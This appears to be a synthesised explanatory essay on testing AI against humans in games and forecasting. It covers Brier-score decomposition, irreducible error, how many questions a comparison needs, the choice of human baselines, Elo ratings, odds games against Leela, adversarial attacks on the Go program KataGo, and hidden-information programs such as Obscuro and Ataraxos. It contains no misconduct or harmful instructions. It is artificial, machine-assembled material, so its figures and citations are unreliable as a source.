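# Testing AI on Games and on Real-World Prediction

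## What separates a clean test from a noisy one

Researchers have compared AI systems with people at games, above all chess, for decades. In recent years they have also compared them at forecasting, where each side gives a probability that some event will happen. A chess match is a cleaner test than a question about next month's election. Both chess players see the whole board, the rules stay the same throughout, and the players can play again if anyone doubts the result. Forecasters can't see how every voter will choose, and a scandal may break next week. The election also happens only once, and a forecaster who gave the winner 60 per cent has neither clearly passed nor clearly failed.

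The election differs from the chess match in at least six ways that the word "uncertain" lumps together. Other tasks have some of these features without the rest.

A task is *fully observed* when the player or forecaster can see everything that bears on the outcome, and *partially observed* otherwise. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber, 2011) places games on a scale of observability, with chess at one end and Battleships near the other, since a Battleships player starts without knowing where the enemy fleet is and finds out shot by shot. Chance is a separate matter. Backgammon players can see the whole board but must roll dice, whereas Battleships involves no dice even though the fleets are hidden. Elections involve both hidden information and chance, because voters hold opinions that polls measure badly and accidents can still happen before the vote.

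Chess also has a complete set of fixed rules, whereas nobody knows exactly how a bad jobs report affects votes, and a pattern that held in the last five elections may fail in the next. A *clean domain* is a task with fixed, known rules, a clear result, and little or no chance in the outcome.

A chess program can also practise. A short piece of code reproduces the game exactly and serves as a *simulator*, a program that lets a system play or replay the task any number of times. Schaul and colleagues point out that a computer can run through millions of board games a second, so the player's thinking time is almost the only limit. Developers can then use *self-play*, in which a system improves by playing against copies of itself. AlphaZero, a program from Google's laboratory DeepMind, trained this way in chess. Nobody can run next month's election repeatedly to find out which campaign events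 matter. Weather forecasters are in between, because their physical models approximate the atmosphere.

Real-world forecasts also take longer to score than games and yield fewer results. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) tested twelve language models on 464 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, such as whether either US presidential candidate's net favourability would be above −8 by 1 September 2024. The questions came from five months of tournament play, and answers arrived an average of 38 days after the forecasts, whereas two chess programs can play 464 games overnight.

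These properties cause different problems. Hidden information and chance limit how well anybody can do. Unknown rules, the lack of a simulator and slow feedback make it harder for both people and machines to learn to do well. A shortage of scored cases only makes it hard to tell who is better.

### The error that nobody can remove

Forecasting tournaments usually use the *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over questions. Lower scores are better. Someone who says 90 per cent scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not. Someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25 whatever happens.

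Suppose an event has a true probability p and a forecaster says q. With probability p the event happens and the score is (1−q)². With probability 1−p it does not, and the score is q². Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, multiplies this out:

expected score = p(1−q)² + (1−p)q² = p(1−p) + (q−p)²

The first term does not contain q, so it is the same for every forecaster, good or bad. Aldous suggests the name "irreducible randomness" for it. The second term is the price of being wrong about the probability. It vanishes only when q equals p, which is why a forecaster does best, on average, by stating an honest figure. (Aldous also warns that real tournaments often use twice the squared error, so a reader has to check the convention before setting scores from two places side by side.)

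When p = 0.6, the first term is 0.24, so a forecaster who knows the true probability expects to score 0.24. One who has no idea and says 0.5 expects 0.25, which is only 0.01 worse. At p = 0.9 the gap is 0.16, because the first forecaster expects 0.09 and the second still expects 0.25. How much skill can improve a score therefore depends heavily on which questions the organisers ask.

It is less obvious what the "true probability" of an election result means, and Aldous leaves that question to the philosophers. The textbook treatment separates two kinds of uncertainty. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) contrasts a coin flip with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person may be equally unsure about both, but can look up the word in a dictionary, whereas nothing settles the flip before the coin lands.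 Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) similarly ask in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* whether social events are more like the roll of a die or the return of a comet.

The line between the two kinds moves when the available information changes. Hüllermeier and Waegeman draw two groups of data points that overlap on a single measurement, so even a perfect model could only give odds in the overlap. With a second measurement, the groups no longer overlap, which shows that the apparent randomness came from the poor description. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) presents a case in which no amount of further data of the usual sort helps, but a single observation from elsewhere gives the answer. On this argument, whether uncertainty is reducible depends on what data one may collect as well as on the uncertainty itself. For example, if polls keep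 missing the same voters, a thousand more of them will not help, but one survey that reaches those voters might.

Some events are unpredictable in principle, and a larger number are unpredictable with the information at hand. A Brier score cannot distinguish between the two. *Irreducible error* is the error that remains for the best possible predictor with the information available, and *noise* is the variation in outcomes which that information does not explain. Both therefore depend on what information is available. Martin and colleagues remark that a film's total takings are far easier to predict after its opening weekend than before. In the same way, a system that finds a useful new source of data lowers the irreducible error itself.

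Catt (2026), in *Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction*, expresses this relativity mathematically using the logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The expected score again splits into two parts. One depends only on the "declared information set", and the other on how far the forecaster's method falls short of the best use of that information. Summarising or discarding information can lower predictability but never raise it. Predictability need not fall steadily as forecasts reach further ahead. In one of Catt's examples, a series with a yearly cycle, the latest value barely helps to predict six months ahead, but it helps more at twelve months than at one.

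The practical limit on prediction may be low even when the theoretical limit is high. Martin and colleagues tried to predict how far posts would spread on Twitter, using an unusual amount of data about the users, the content and its past performance. Their best model explained less than half of the variance. They then simulated the spreading process so they could give the predictor perfect knowledge of it, which made much better predictions possible under some settings. But a small error in the assumed quality of the posts lowered the limit substantially, and they concluded that realistic limits are close to what they had already achieved. This result comes from a simulation of one network, so it doesn't establish the limit for elections, but it shows that small gaps in knowledge can lower the limit sharply.

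Nobody observes p, so nobody can read the floor off a real record of forecasts. What one can compute is a decomposition due to Allan Murphy (1973), which MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, explains for a forecaster who sorts questions into bins and gives the same probability to everything in a bin. With MacKay's signs turned round so that lower is better:

Brier score = f(1−f) + average of (q_k − f_k)² − average of (f_k − f)²

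Here f is the share of all the events that happened, q_k is the probability given to bin k, f_k is the share of events in that bin that happened, and each average weights the bins by their number of questions. The three terms are called uncertainty, reliability and resolution. Suppose 40 of 100 events happened. The forecaster gave 0.7 to fifty of them, of which 30 happened, and 0.2 to the other fifty, of which 10 happened. Uncertainty is 0.24. The forecast for the first bin was ten points too high, so reliability adds 0.005. The shares that happened in the two bins, 0.6 and 0.2, are each twenty points from the overall share, so resolution subtracts 0.04. The score is 0.205.

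The uncertainty term is the score of a forecaster who knows only the overall frequency, say 0.4, and forecasts it every time. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) therefore treats it as the mark that any useful forecast has to beat. The irreducible error is lower than this by the resolution that the best possible forecaster would achieve. Past scores can show that someone reached a certain resolution, but not that nobody could have reached more. *Headroom* is the distance between the best human performance, which tournaments can measure, and the best possible performance, which remains open to argument.

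### How many questions it takes

Noise also makes differences slow to show. Go back to the two forecasters at p = 0.6, and score both on the same questions. When the event happens, the one who says 0.6 gains 0.09 on the one who says 0.5. When it does not, the better forecaster loses 0.11. The average gain is 0.01 and the standard deviation, the typical size of the swing from question to question, is about 0.098, nearly ten times as large. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard formula for the number of questions that a comparison of this kind needs:

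n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance ÷ (average difference)²

The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, which would wrongly find a difference between two equal forecasters one time in twenty. The 0.84 gives the test an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. With a variance of 0.0096 and a difference of 0.01, the test needs about 750 questions.

Now take a chess player who wins 85 per cent of decisive games, that is, games that do not end in a draw. The same standards, applied to the hypothesis that the two players are equal, call for about 14 decisive games. (That is the usual approximation; an exact count of the possible results gives 15.)

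Both figures rest on assumptions. The forecasting figure of 750 assumes that every question has the same true probability, that one forecaster always gives that probability while the other always says 0.5, and that no question's outcome affects another's. The chess figure of 14 assumes that the player's winning chances stay constant from game to game, and it ignores draws, so if half the games are drawn the match takes 28. Part of the gap between the two figures comes from the size of the chess player's edge rather than from noise, because 85 per cent is a very large edge. A player who wins 60 per cent of decisive games needs about 194 of them.

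But forecasting is also harder to test because the penalty for an error is its square, (q−p)². A ten-point error adds a penalty of 0.01 and a five-point error adds 0.0025, so halving the error quadruples the number of questions needed, to about 3,000 in this example. Lopsided questions reduce the number needed. When the true probability is 0.9 and the weaker forecaster says 0.8, about 280 are enough.

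MacKay reaches similar conclusions by a different method. On questions near 50 per cent, a forecaster who is always ten percentage points off has a 16 per cent chance of beating one who knows the true probabilities over 100 questions, and a 2 per cent chance over 400. The figure of 750 is higher because it takes more questions to show that a lead isn't luck than to gain one. At 400 questions the better forecaster almost always leads, but the lead passes the 5 per cent test only about half the time. MacKay won his mathematics department's tournament on the 64 matches of the 2010 football World Cup by 0.002, over a colleague who had been copying the bookmakers' odds. He now reckons that a winner needs a margin of about 0.02 before anyone should rule out luck.

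With many contestants, the most accurate forecaster can be unlikely to win. Aldous simulated a 100-question tournament with 300 forecasters whose typical errors ranged evenly from zero to 30 points. The winner most often ranked around 100th in accuracy, and the most accurate forecaster never won. The best forecasters give nearly the same answers and get nearly the same scores, while some of the many slightly worse ones score higher because their errors happen to lean toward the actual outcomes. The effect weakens when even the best contestants make sizeable errors, and Aldous concedes that real forecasters read the same news, so their errors are not independent, unlike those in his simulation. The result is still a reason to distrust the top of any long leaderboard.

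Real-world questions are not independent either. Tournaments often split one uncertain quantity into several questions. Lu mentions questions that ask whether inflation will be below 2 per cent, between 2 and 3, or above 3, all of which are settled by the same price index figure. Miller found that on one reading test, where many questions share a passage, the correct margin of error was three times the margin calculated as if the questions were independent. That is equivalent to having a ninth as many questions. A few hundred forecasting questions about one election season may therefore provide much less evidence than their number suggests.

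A result is called *parity* when the data are not enough to distinguish an AI's accuracy from that of a human group. If the test had only 100 or 200 questions, either the AI or the humans could still be more accurate.

### Better than which humans

Chess also makes it easy to compare a program with humans. Players have ratings and there is a world champion, so a program that beats the champion has more or less beaten everyone. Forecasting and most other work have no such ranking, so the claim that an AI "outperforms humans" can be true or false depending on the *baseline*, which is the simple method, market price or human group its score is compared with.

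In Lu's test the best model, OpenAI's o3 from 2025, scored 0.135. That is better than the 0.149 an earlier study reported for a human crowd, but worse than the 0.121 reported for another group in the paper behind ForecastBench, a running benchmark of AI forecasts. Those groups answered different questions of different difficulty, so Lu says only that the models "ostensibly" surpass the crowd. The models did significantly worse than Metaculus's *Pro forecasters*, people with strong records who were paid to forecast some of the same questions.

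Proposals for the human baseline differ as widely. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, working with the same instructions and tools as the AI. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests skill at designing experiments, sets a much higher standard, and a system could comfortably pass the first baseline but fail this one. Its 24 experts had research experience in the field of their task and were paid for 4 to 16 hours of background reading beforehand. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. They had a coding model to carry out their experiments but no AI help in designing or interpreting them.

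Even the term "expert" is imprecise. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI tests in chemistry and biology, includes an example paragraph in which microbiologists average 71.2 per cent on questions in their own specialism and 58.3 per cent on questions in a neighbouring one. The standard calls for testers to report how much time people had, what they could look up and what motivated them, because a careless test can underrate people as well as models. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) criticises many studies for neglecting these issues and using whoever is easy to recruit, such as graduate students or collaborators.

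The two most demanding human baselines in forecasting are superforecasters and crowds. A *superforecaster* is a person selected for unusually accurate forecasts in past tournaments. A crowd is more accurate than its typical member because averaging cancels errors in opposite directions. Suppose one person says 0.5 and another says 0.7 about an event whose true probability is 0.6. Each has an expected Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better, while their average, 0.6, has an expected score of 0.24. The people don't need to discuss anything or know who is right, but averaging doesn't remove an error they all share.

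Comparisons between AI and people are harder to interpret when either side uses tools. Lu gave the models up to 30 news summaries per question, had them answer five times, and combined the answers. The resulting score is for a *forecasting system*, which is one or more language models with added search, data and aggregation steps, rather than for the model alone. Likewise, a person who can use a search engine or the same forecasting system is a different opponent from a person working without tools.

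If the best human forecasters are already close to the irreducible error that noise causes, even a far more capable AI could beat them only slightly. If their error is well above that minimum, a larger lead is possible, but noise will make it slow to show in the scores.

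## Chess and Go

Neither chess nor Go has the irreducible error that limits forecasters. The games have no hidden information and no element of chance, so every position has a fixed result under perfect play, and a player who gets a worse result has made a mistake. The room for improvement extends to perfect play, but nobody knows what that looks like because the games are too large to work through to the end. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on machine learning and games, gives about 10^47 possible positions for chess. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) gives roughly 10^170 for Go.

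### How the programs choose a move

A chess program generates every legal move from the current position, then the opponent's legal replies to each, then its own replies to those, and so on, building a tree of possible futures. It can rarely follow a branch to checkmate, so it stops after some number of moves and scores the resulting position. Then it works backwards, assuming that each side picks its best move. If the opponent has two replies to a move, one worth +1 to the program and the other −3, the move is worth −3.

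Searching ahead through moves works because the rules are exact, so every branch is a possible game, and because the program starts with the position of every piece. In Fog of War chess, a variant that hides most of the opponent's pieces, the program would first have to estimate where they are.

IBM's Deep Blue, a purpose-built chess computer, relied on fast search of this kind. Human experts wrote its formula for scoring positions and its rules for discarding unpromising branches, and added tables of opening moves and endgames. Garry Kasparov, the world champion, beat an early version 4–2 in 1996 and lost to its successor 3½–2½ in 1997. Only three of the six games in 1997 had a winner, too few to show which player was stronger. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), by AI Impacts, a research group that compiles histories of AI progress, therefore does not count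 the match as proof that Deep Blue was stronger.

Computers took longer to beat the best players at Go than at chess, because a Go player has around 300 moves to choose from and nobody managed to write a good formula for scoring a position. DeepMind's AlphaGo instead used neural networks, which its developers trained on professional games and then by self-play. It beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016. Wu recounts in *Google Brain artificial neural networks* that a later version won all 60 of its games against leading professionals. In May 2017, AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, 3–0.

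AlphaGo Zero, which followed in October 2017, used no human games, and AlphaZero extended the method to chess and to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. In both programs, a neural network estimates which moves in a position are promising and who is likely to win. A search uses those estimates to look ahead, and usually finds a better move than the network would have picked alone. The program plays whole games against itself this way and records the positions, the moves that the search rated highest and the winner. Training then adjusts the network to predict those moves and results better, which makes the search stronger in the next games, and the cycle repeats. Because the rules determine who won, producing more scored examples takes only computer time.

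In 2017 AlphaZero played 100 games of chess against Stockfish, a leading conventional program, and won 28, drew 72 and lost none. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that Stockfish examined about 70 million positions a second and AlphaZero about 80,000. AlphaZero made up for examining almost 900 times fewer positions by selecting them better.

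### Elo ratings and the climb past people

Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. The difference between two ratings predicts the share of the points that each player will take, where a win counts 1 and a draw ½:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Here d is the player's rating minus the opponent's. A player rated 200 points above an opponent is expected to score 76 per cent of the available game points, and one rated 400 above, 91 per cent. After each game, both ratings change according to how far the result differed from the prediction. The formula can also convert a score into a rating difference, so AlphaZero's 64 points out of 100 against Stockfish correspond to a lead of about 100 Elo. The scale has no upper limit, and a rating measures a player's strength relative to other players without directly measuring how far any of them is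 from perfect play.

On this scale a beginner is around 800 and an average player around 1500. AI Impacts puts the first complete chess program, from 1957, at about 800, but it takes that figure from a chart by the roboticist Hans Moravec that cites no source. Later figures come from the rating list of the Swedish Chess Computer Association and are more reliable. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* starts with a 1984 machine, the Novag Super Constellation, at 1631. In 2006 the program Rybka reached 2902, above Kasparov's 2851 and the 2882 that Magnus Carlsen reached in 2014, which was still the human record when AI Impacts wrote. So machines took about 49 years to go from beginner level to better than any human, and the last 22 of those years to go there from slightly above average.

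The programs' ratings kept rising. By July 2020 the best program on the Swedish list was rated 3558, and the rating formula predicts that Carlsen at his peak would score about 2 per cent of the points against it. This estimate is rough because programs earn their ratings mostly against other programs, while people earn theirs against people. Human ratings have not risen in the same way. Slovenske novice's *Za uvod bojevit remi, napoveduje se zanimiv dvoboj za naslov svetovnega prvaka* (2026) reported that Carlsen was barely keeping a 2800 rating after some poor results.

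Go programs took at least 30 years to progress from beginner to superhuman strength. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, dates the first program to 1968, beginner strength to 1987 at the latest, and superhuman strength to 2017. Much of the improvement came late. At the end of 1997, three trainee professionals from Taiwan gave Handtalk, then the leading program, an eleven-stone handicap, according to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*. By 2011 the program Zen played like a strong amateur, and in 2016 Lee Sedol lost to a program that had no handicap.

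Grace chose 2017 partly by inference. The October version of AlphaGo won 89 of 100 games against the version that had played Ke Jie. If the earlier version would have won more than 11 per cent of its games against Ke Jie, which seems a safe assumption after its 3–0 win, the later one should win more than half. This reasoning assumes that strength against one opponent carries over to another. Elo ratings rely on the same assumption, which usually holds.

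The human play that programs are compared with also changes. The writer Henrik Karlsson describes research that found a shift in professional Go about 18 months after AlphaGo's victory, around the time the open-source program Leela Zero appeared. Players could then run a strong program at home and see which moves it was evaluating.

### Playing with a piece missing

Once a machine wins or draws every even game, more even games show little about how much stronger it is. Handicap games, called odds games in chess, show more. The stronger side starts without a pawn, a knight or a more valuable piece, and the handicap at which the two sides score equally measures the gap in strength in units of material. These games can also show where a player falls short of perfect play. An extra knight is enough to win if the player who has it makes no serious mistake, so a grandmaster who loses with that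 advantage must have made a serious mistake.

The best current evidence comes from special versions of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's ideas, which the grandmaster Larry Kaufman runs on his home computers. Hikaru Nakamura, the world's number two according to The Spectator's *Man and machine*, played three matches against them. *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025) reports that he lost 14–2 with an extra knight, lost 9½–4½ with an extra rook, and drew with an extra queen. By the Elo formula, the first score implies that Leela played about 340 points better than Nakamura while a knight down, though 16 games give only a rough estimate.

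Those were blitz or faster games, in which each player has a few minutes or less, and people make many more mistakes at that speed. Slower games narrow the gap, but less than one might expect. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports 18 games against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, with 15 minutes per player plus ten seconds per move. Leela started without one of its knights and won 14, drew 2 and lost 2.

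Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes the strictest test, held in November 2025. The players competed in person at a chess club, which made cheating hard, and could win cash prizes. Each had 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds per move, while Leela played at blitz speed. Playing without one of its rooks, Leela won 18 of 31 games, drew 8 and lost 5. Its opponents' ratings averaged 2166, so by the Elo formula Leela performed at 2321, roughly the level of a FIDE Master, two titles below grandmaster. Everyone who beat Leela played with at least 97 per cent accuracy, as measured by Stockfish, and some players lost with 90 to 92 per cent.

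From these games and earlier ones, Leela Chess Zero estimates that at slow speeds a player rated about 2400 would break even with an extra rook, and one rated about 2600 with an extra knight. The second figure is shakier, since only two of the Jerusalem games were at knight odds. If it is right, a world-class player near 2800 would beat Leela with an extra knight and break even with somewhat less. That fits the 2.4 pawns that Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* gives as the current handicap, up from about one pawn when machines first beat champions, in an essay that uses chess to guess how much room forecasters have. (A knight is worth about three pawns.)

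The limit is much higher at blitz speed. In early 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player to achieve a winning score over 30 consecutive games in which Leela started without its queen and the human without a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) lists more than 400 games by leading players at the slower of the permitted speeds. Only Jeffery Xiong, one of the strongest blitz players in the world, finished with a winning score, 20 to 14.

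Part of Leela's success comes from exploiting its opponent's weaknesses. *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* explains this with rock-paper-scissors. Someone who picks at random can't lose in the long run, but a player does better against an opponent with habits by exploiting them. Similarly, the odds versions of Leela avoid exchanges and keep the position complicated, even when a plainer move is objectively better. An ordinary engine, which looks for the best move against perfect replies, does far worse at odds. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal, who was rated only about 1100, won about half the time against Stockfish when starting two bishops ahead.

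So the handicap depends on how well the machine sets problems for people, and it may grow as programmers get better at making it do that. But the mistakes people make are real, however the machine provokes them. At slow speeds, the best humans are at least two or three pawns short of perfect play, a large gap given that one pawn often decides a game between grandmasters.

### How weak players beat superhuman Go programs

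The programs are also some way from perfect play. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attack on KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The researchers trained a second program solely to beat KataGo, by having it play against a fixed copy and learn from what worked. It won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, but it plays so badly otherwise that amateurs beat it.

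Its main method is to lure KataGo into forming a ring of connected stones and then to surround the ring. In Go, a player captures stones by occupying every empty point next to them. KataGo misjudges the safety of ring-shaped groups and keeps playing elsewhere until it is too late to save them. The attack could succeed even when KataGo used up to ten million visits per move, where a visit is roughly one position examined. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the method and won convincingly against several superhuman programs without computer help.

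KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from such attacks to the training data. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested this defence. The researchers gave their earlier attacker some further training against the December 2023 version of KataGo, and it won 65 per cent of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move. The developer added positions from the new attacks as well. After another round of training, an attacker beat the next version in 56 per cent of games, even at 65,536 visits, by building a larger and more oblong ring. These win rates were well below the original ones, so the defence made the attack harder, but losing more than half its games to an attacker is still a serious failure for a superhuman program.

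KataGo beats professionals, the attacker beats KataGo, and amateurs beat the attacker, so Elo ratings, which give each player a single number, can't describe all three results. Self-play probably contributes to KataGo's weakness, because a program that practises against itself sees only the kinds of position that its own style leads to. The matches against Lee Sedol and Ke Jie show that a program can beat the best human players when they play as they normally do, but it may still play badly in some positions, and a person who knows those positions may be able to beat it.

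### Were the contests equal?

Kasparov complained after 1997 that he had never seen Deep Blue's earlier games, while IBM's team had prepared openings with him in mind, though the team said none of that preparation came up. He also got tired and nervous, which a computer does not. Canaan and colleagues sort complaints like these into seven kinds of difference between the two sides: information, controls, practice, access to reference material, computing power, felt pressure and common sense. The first two matter a lot in video games, where a program may read the state of the game directly while a person has to watch a screen. They hardly matter in Go. A person placed AlphaGo's stones on the board, and this did not make the match less fair.

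The other differences are large, but it's hard to say what would remove them. Canaan and colleagues point out that if Kasparov had been allowed a computer of his own, the same program would have ended up choosing the moves for both sides. If the machine had instead been denied stored openings and search because they are mere calculation, it would have had to give up every other technique too, since calculation is all a computer does. Between two people, better preparation, deeper calculation and steadier nerves all count as skill. Canaan and colleagues conclude that only a machine practically identical to a human could compete on fully equal terms, but they don't think this makes the results worthless. A system that remembers everything and calculates quickly may still be useful to someone who wants a hard problem solved.

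The complaints are much stronger against the claim that a winning machine is as intelligent as a person than against the claim that it plays better. In Jerusalem, Leela played up to a dozen people at once on a single graphics card. Its opponents had an extra rook and far more time, yet it won more than three games for each one it lost.

A victory is also weak evidence of how a system would do on other tasks. Volz and Naujoks (*Towards Game-Playing AI Benchmarks via Performance Reporting Standards*, 2020) object that a famous match tests one expensive system on one problem under one set of conditions, so nobody can tell which part of the system mattered or where else it would work. AlphaZero needed separate training for each of its three games. General language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, instead learn about chess mainly from text. Gwern's *‘AI chess’ directory* lists research on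 them going back to 2020. It includes work by Toshniwal and colleagues (2021) on whether a language model can keep track of the pieces from the moves alone, a problem that doesn't arise for Stockfish because its code stores the board.

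## Games with hidden information or dice

Chess and Go have neither hidden information nor chance, so they can't show which of the two would hinder a program more. Fog of War chess and Stratego have hidden information but no dice, backgammon has dice but no hidden information, and poker has both hidden cards and a random deal.

### Chess with most of the board hidden

Fog of War chess uses the ordinary pieces and board, but each player sees only their own pieces and the squares those pieces could legally move to. There is no check or checkmate. A player wins by capturing the enemy king, and the loser may not have been able to see the piece that captured it before it moved.

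The usual search through moves and replies does not work here, because the opponent's best reply depends on what the opponent can see and guess. A program that always makes the same move in the same situation also reveals its hidden pieces to anyone who has studied its games. Strong play therefore needs some bluffing and random choice. Game theorists' standard is a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own. In a two-player game where one player's gain is the other's loss, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy and plays each side equally often at least breaks even on average, even if the opponent knows the strategy.

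*General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2026) describes Obscuro, a program that computes an approximate equilibrium at every move. It keeps a complete list of the positions that fit everything it has observed, usually no more than a million. That is too many to analyse, so it picks at most a few hundred at random. It then uses these positions and its calculations from the previous move to build a tree of possible continuations.

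Zhang and Sandholm's shortcut is to leave out of the tree positions that matter only through long chains of reasoning about what each player knows the other knows. Two positions that look unrelated can be connected through nine levels of "I think that you think", and earlier methods had to work through every level. The shortcut is not guaranteed to be correct in general, but it often works well in practice.

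Obscuro then alternates between computing an approximate equilibrium for the current tree and extending the tree along the most promising lines until its time runs out. The ordinary chess engine Stockfish scores the positions at the ends of the branches as if both players could see everything. The equilibrium gives each move a probability, and Obscuro chooses at random among at most three of the most probable moves. When it calculates that choosing at random is risky, it plays the most probable move. With these limits on randomness, the full program scored 70.2 per cent over 1,000 games against a version that randomised more freely.

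Obscuro scored 85.1 per cent against the previous best program, published by Zhang and Sandholm in 2021, with 834 wins, 33 draws and 133 losses. It then won 97 of 100 games against people rated between 1450 and 2006 on chess.com. Zhang and Sandholm left out another 17 games, for reasons such as lost connections and opponents who were clearly losing on purpose. Finally, Obscuro beat the site's top-ranked player 16–4 over two days.

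Two equal players would produce a result at least as lopsided as 16–4 only about once in 85 matches, so Obscuro was very probably the better player. The size of its lead is much less certain, because the result is compatible with a true winning rate from about 56 to 94 per cent. Each side had three minutes plus two seconds per move, the usual speed for this variant, but people make many mistakes at that speed.

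A 16–4 score corresponds to a lead of about 240 Elo, whereas by 2020 the best ordinary chess program was almost 700 points above Carlsen's peak. The fog may explain part of the difference, but ordinary chess programs have had decades more development. Obscuro ran on consumer hardware and still improved with more time, scoring 52.3 per cent with 16 seconds per move against a copy of itself with 8.

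Hidden information adds some luck to the results. Zhang and Sandholm point out that even a perfect player would occasionally lose to an opponent who moves at random, since a good guess about the hidden pieces can still be wrong. But both players face this uncertainty. Even the most skilled forecaster would have some irreducible error in predicting where every enemy piece stood, while a player only has to guess better than the opponent, or make better use of the guesses, to win.

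### Stratego

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of various ranks, including a flag, and wins by capturing the opponent's flag. Players can see where the opponent's pieces stand but not what they are. When two pieces battle, both players learn their identities and at least one piece leaves the board. There are more than 10^33 possible arrangements, compared with 1,326 possible hands for a player in Texas hold'em poker. DeepMind's program DeepNash reached the top three on a Stratego website in 2022 but, according to Infobae's *Una IA le ganó al mejor jugador de Stratego de la historia* (2026), never consistently beat the best human players.

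*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2026) describes Ataraxos, the first program to do so. It learned by self-play, as AlphaZero did in chess, with one neural network for arranging the pieces and another for moving them. Self-play is less stable when information is hidden, because each side keeps adjusting to the other's latest strategy and the two can end up cycling through the same strategies. To counter this, the researchers allowed large changes of strategy early in training and smaller ones later. They also pushed the program toward varied play, strongly at first and then gradually less.

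Obscuro's method of listing every possible position is impractical with 10^33 arrangements. Ataraxos instead uses a *belief network*, a neural network that estimates what the opponent's hidden pieces are. The researchers trained the network on self-play games, where every piece's true identity is recorded, to predict those identities from what one player had seen. The network guesses the hidden pieces one at a time and takes its earlier guesses into account. For example, once it has placed the flag on one square, it can avoid placing a second flag on another.

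Before each move, Ataraxos uses this network to generate possible enemy arrangements, with more likely ones appearing more often. It plays out each candidate move against these arrangements, looking up to 40 moves ahead counting both sides, and averages the predicted results. It then raises the probabilities of the moves that did well and picks a move at random according to the new probabilities. Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm (2026), in *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games*, argue that making only one such adjustment limits what the program can gain from search. They let programs train further during play, and in Battleship a program that did this won more than 80 per cent of its games against one that did not.

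The belief network learned from games between copies of Ataraxos, so it estimates how Ataraxos would have arranged the pieces. This is a weakness against people, who may arrange them quite differently. To help the network cope with unfamiliar positions, the researchers randomly switched off parts of it during training.

The main test was a 20-game match against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion. Clubic's *Après les échecs et le Go, l'IA fait tomber Stratego* dates the match to July 2025. Ataraxos won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1. Niemeijer had three weeks to play the games, so he could look for weaknesses between them, and he earned an extra $100 for each win. Ataraxos did not adapt to him. Unlike the Go player who learned to beat KataGo, Niemeijer found no reliable weakness. Visitors to that year's world championship won 2 of their 40 games against Ataraxos.

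Sokota and colleagues made their match 20 games long partly because good Stratego players have to randomise. As a result, a competent player beats a top player more often than in chess, although neither game has dice. Such upsets are even more common in Barrage Stratego, a variant with eight pieces a side. Their program played four 50-game series of Barrage against three of the four top-ranked human players and won all four series.

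Training Ataraxos took 16 graphics processors for a week and four more for four days. Infobae puts the cost at under $8,000 and reports the researchers' estimate that training DeepNash again would cost $3 million to $4.5 million at current prices. Part of the saving came from a simulator the team wrote to run millions of moves a second. Ataraxos also learned more from each game, needing only about a thirtieth as many self-play games as DeepNash.

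### Generals.io

Generals.io is an online strategy game in which two armies spread across a grid and try to capture each other's base. Players see only the squares they own and the ones next to them, plus a scoreboard with each side's total land and army. Both players move at once, every half second. The map and starting positions are random, but after that the rules alone determine what each move does.

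In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a program for seven days on four graphics processors. It learned only from wins and losses in games against itself, without human examples or bonus points for good intermediate positions. The developers first placed the two bases a few squares apart, because a program that moves at random almost never finds a distant one. They moved the bases further apart as the program improved.

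The program won 189–67 (74 per cent) against the player whom the community regards as the best ever, and 32–18 (64 per cent) against the other top human. During two months on the public site, it finished first in all ten weekly rankings and won 82.5 per cent of its 1,147 rated games. It acted at the same half-second pace as people, but turns that short probably favour a computer.

This program has no separate belief network, but part of its main network seems to work like one. After the armies had met but before the program had seen the enemy base, one component put most weight on the correct three-by-three block of squares 32 per cent of the time, compared with 1.6 per cent for a random guess.

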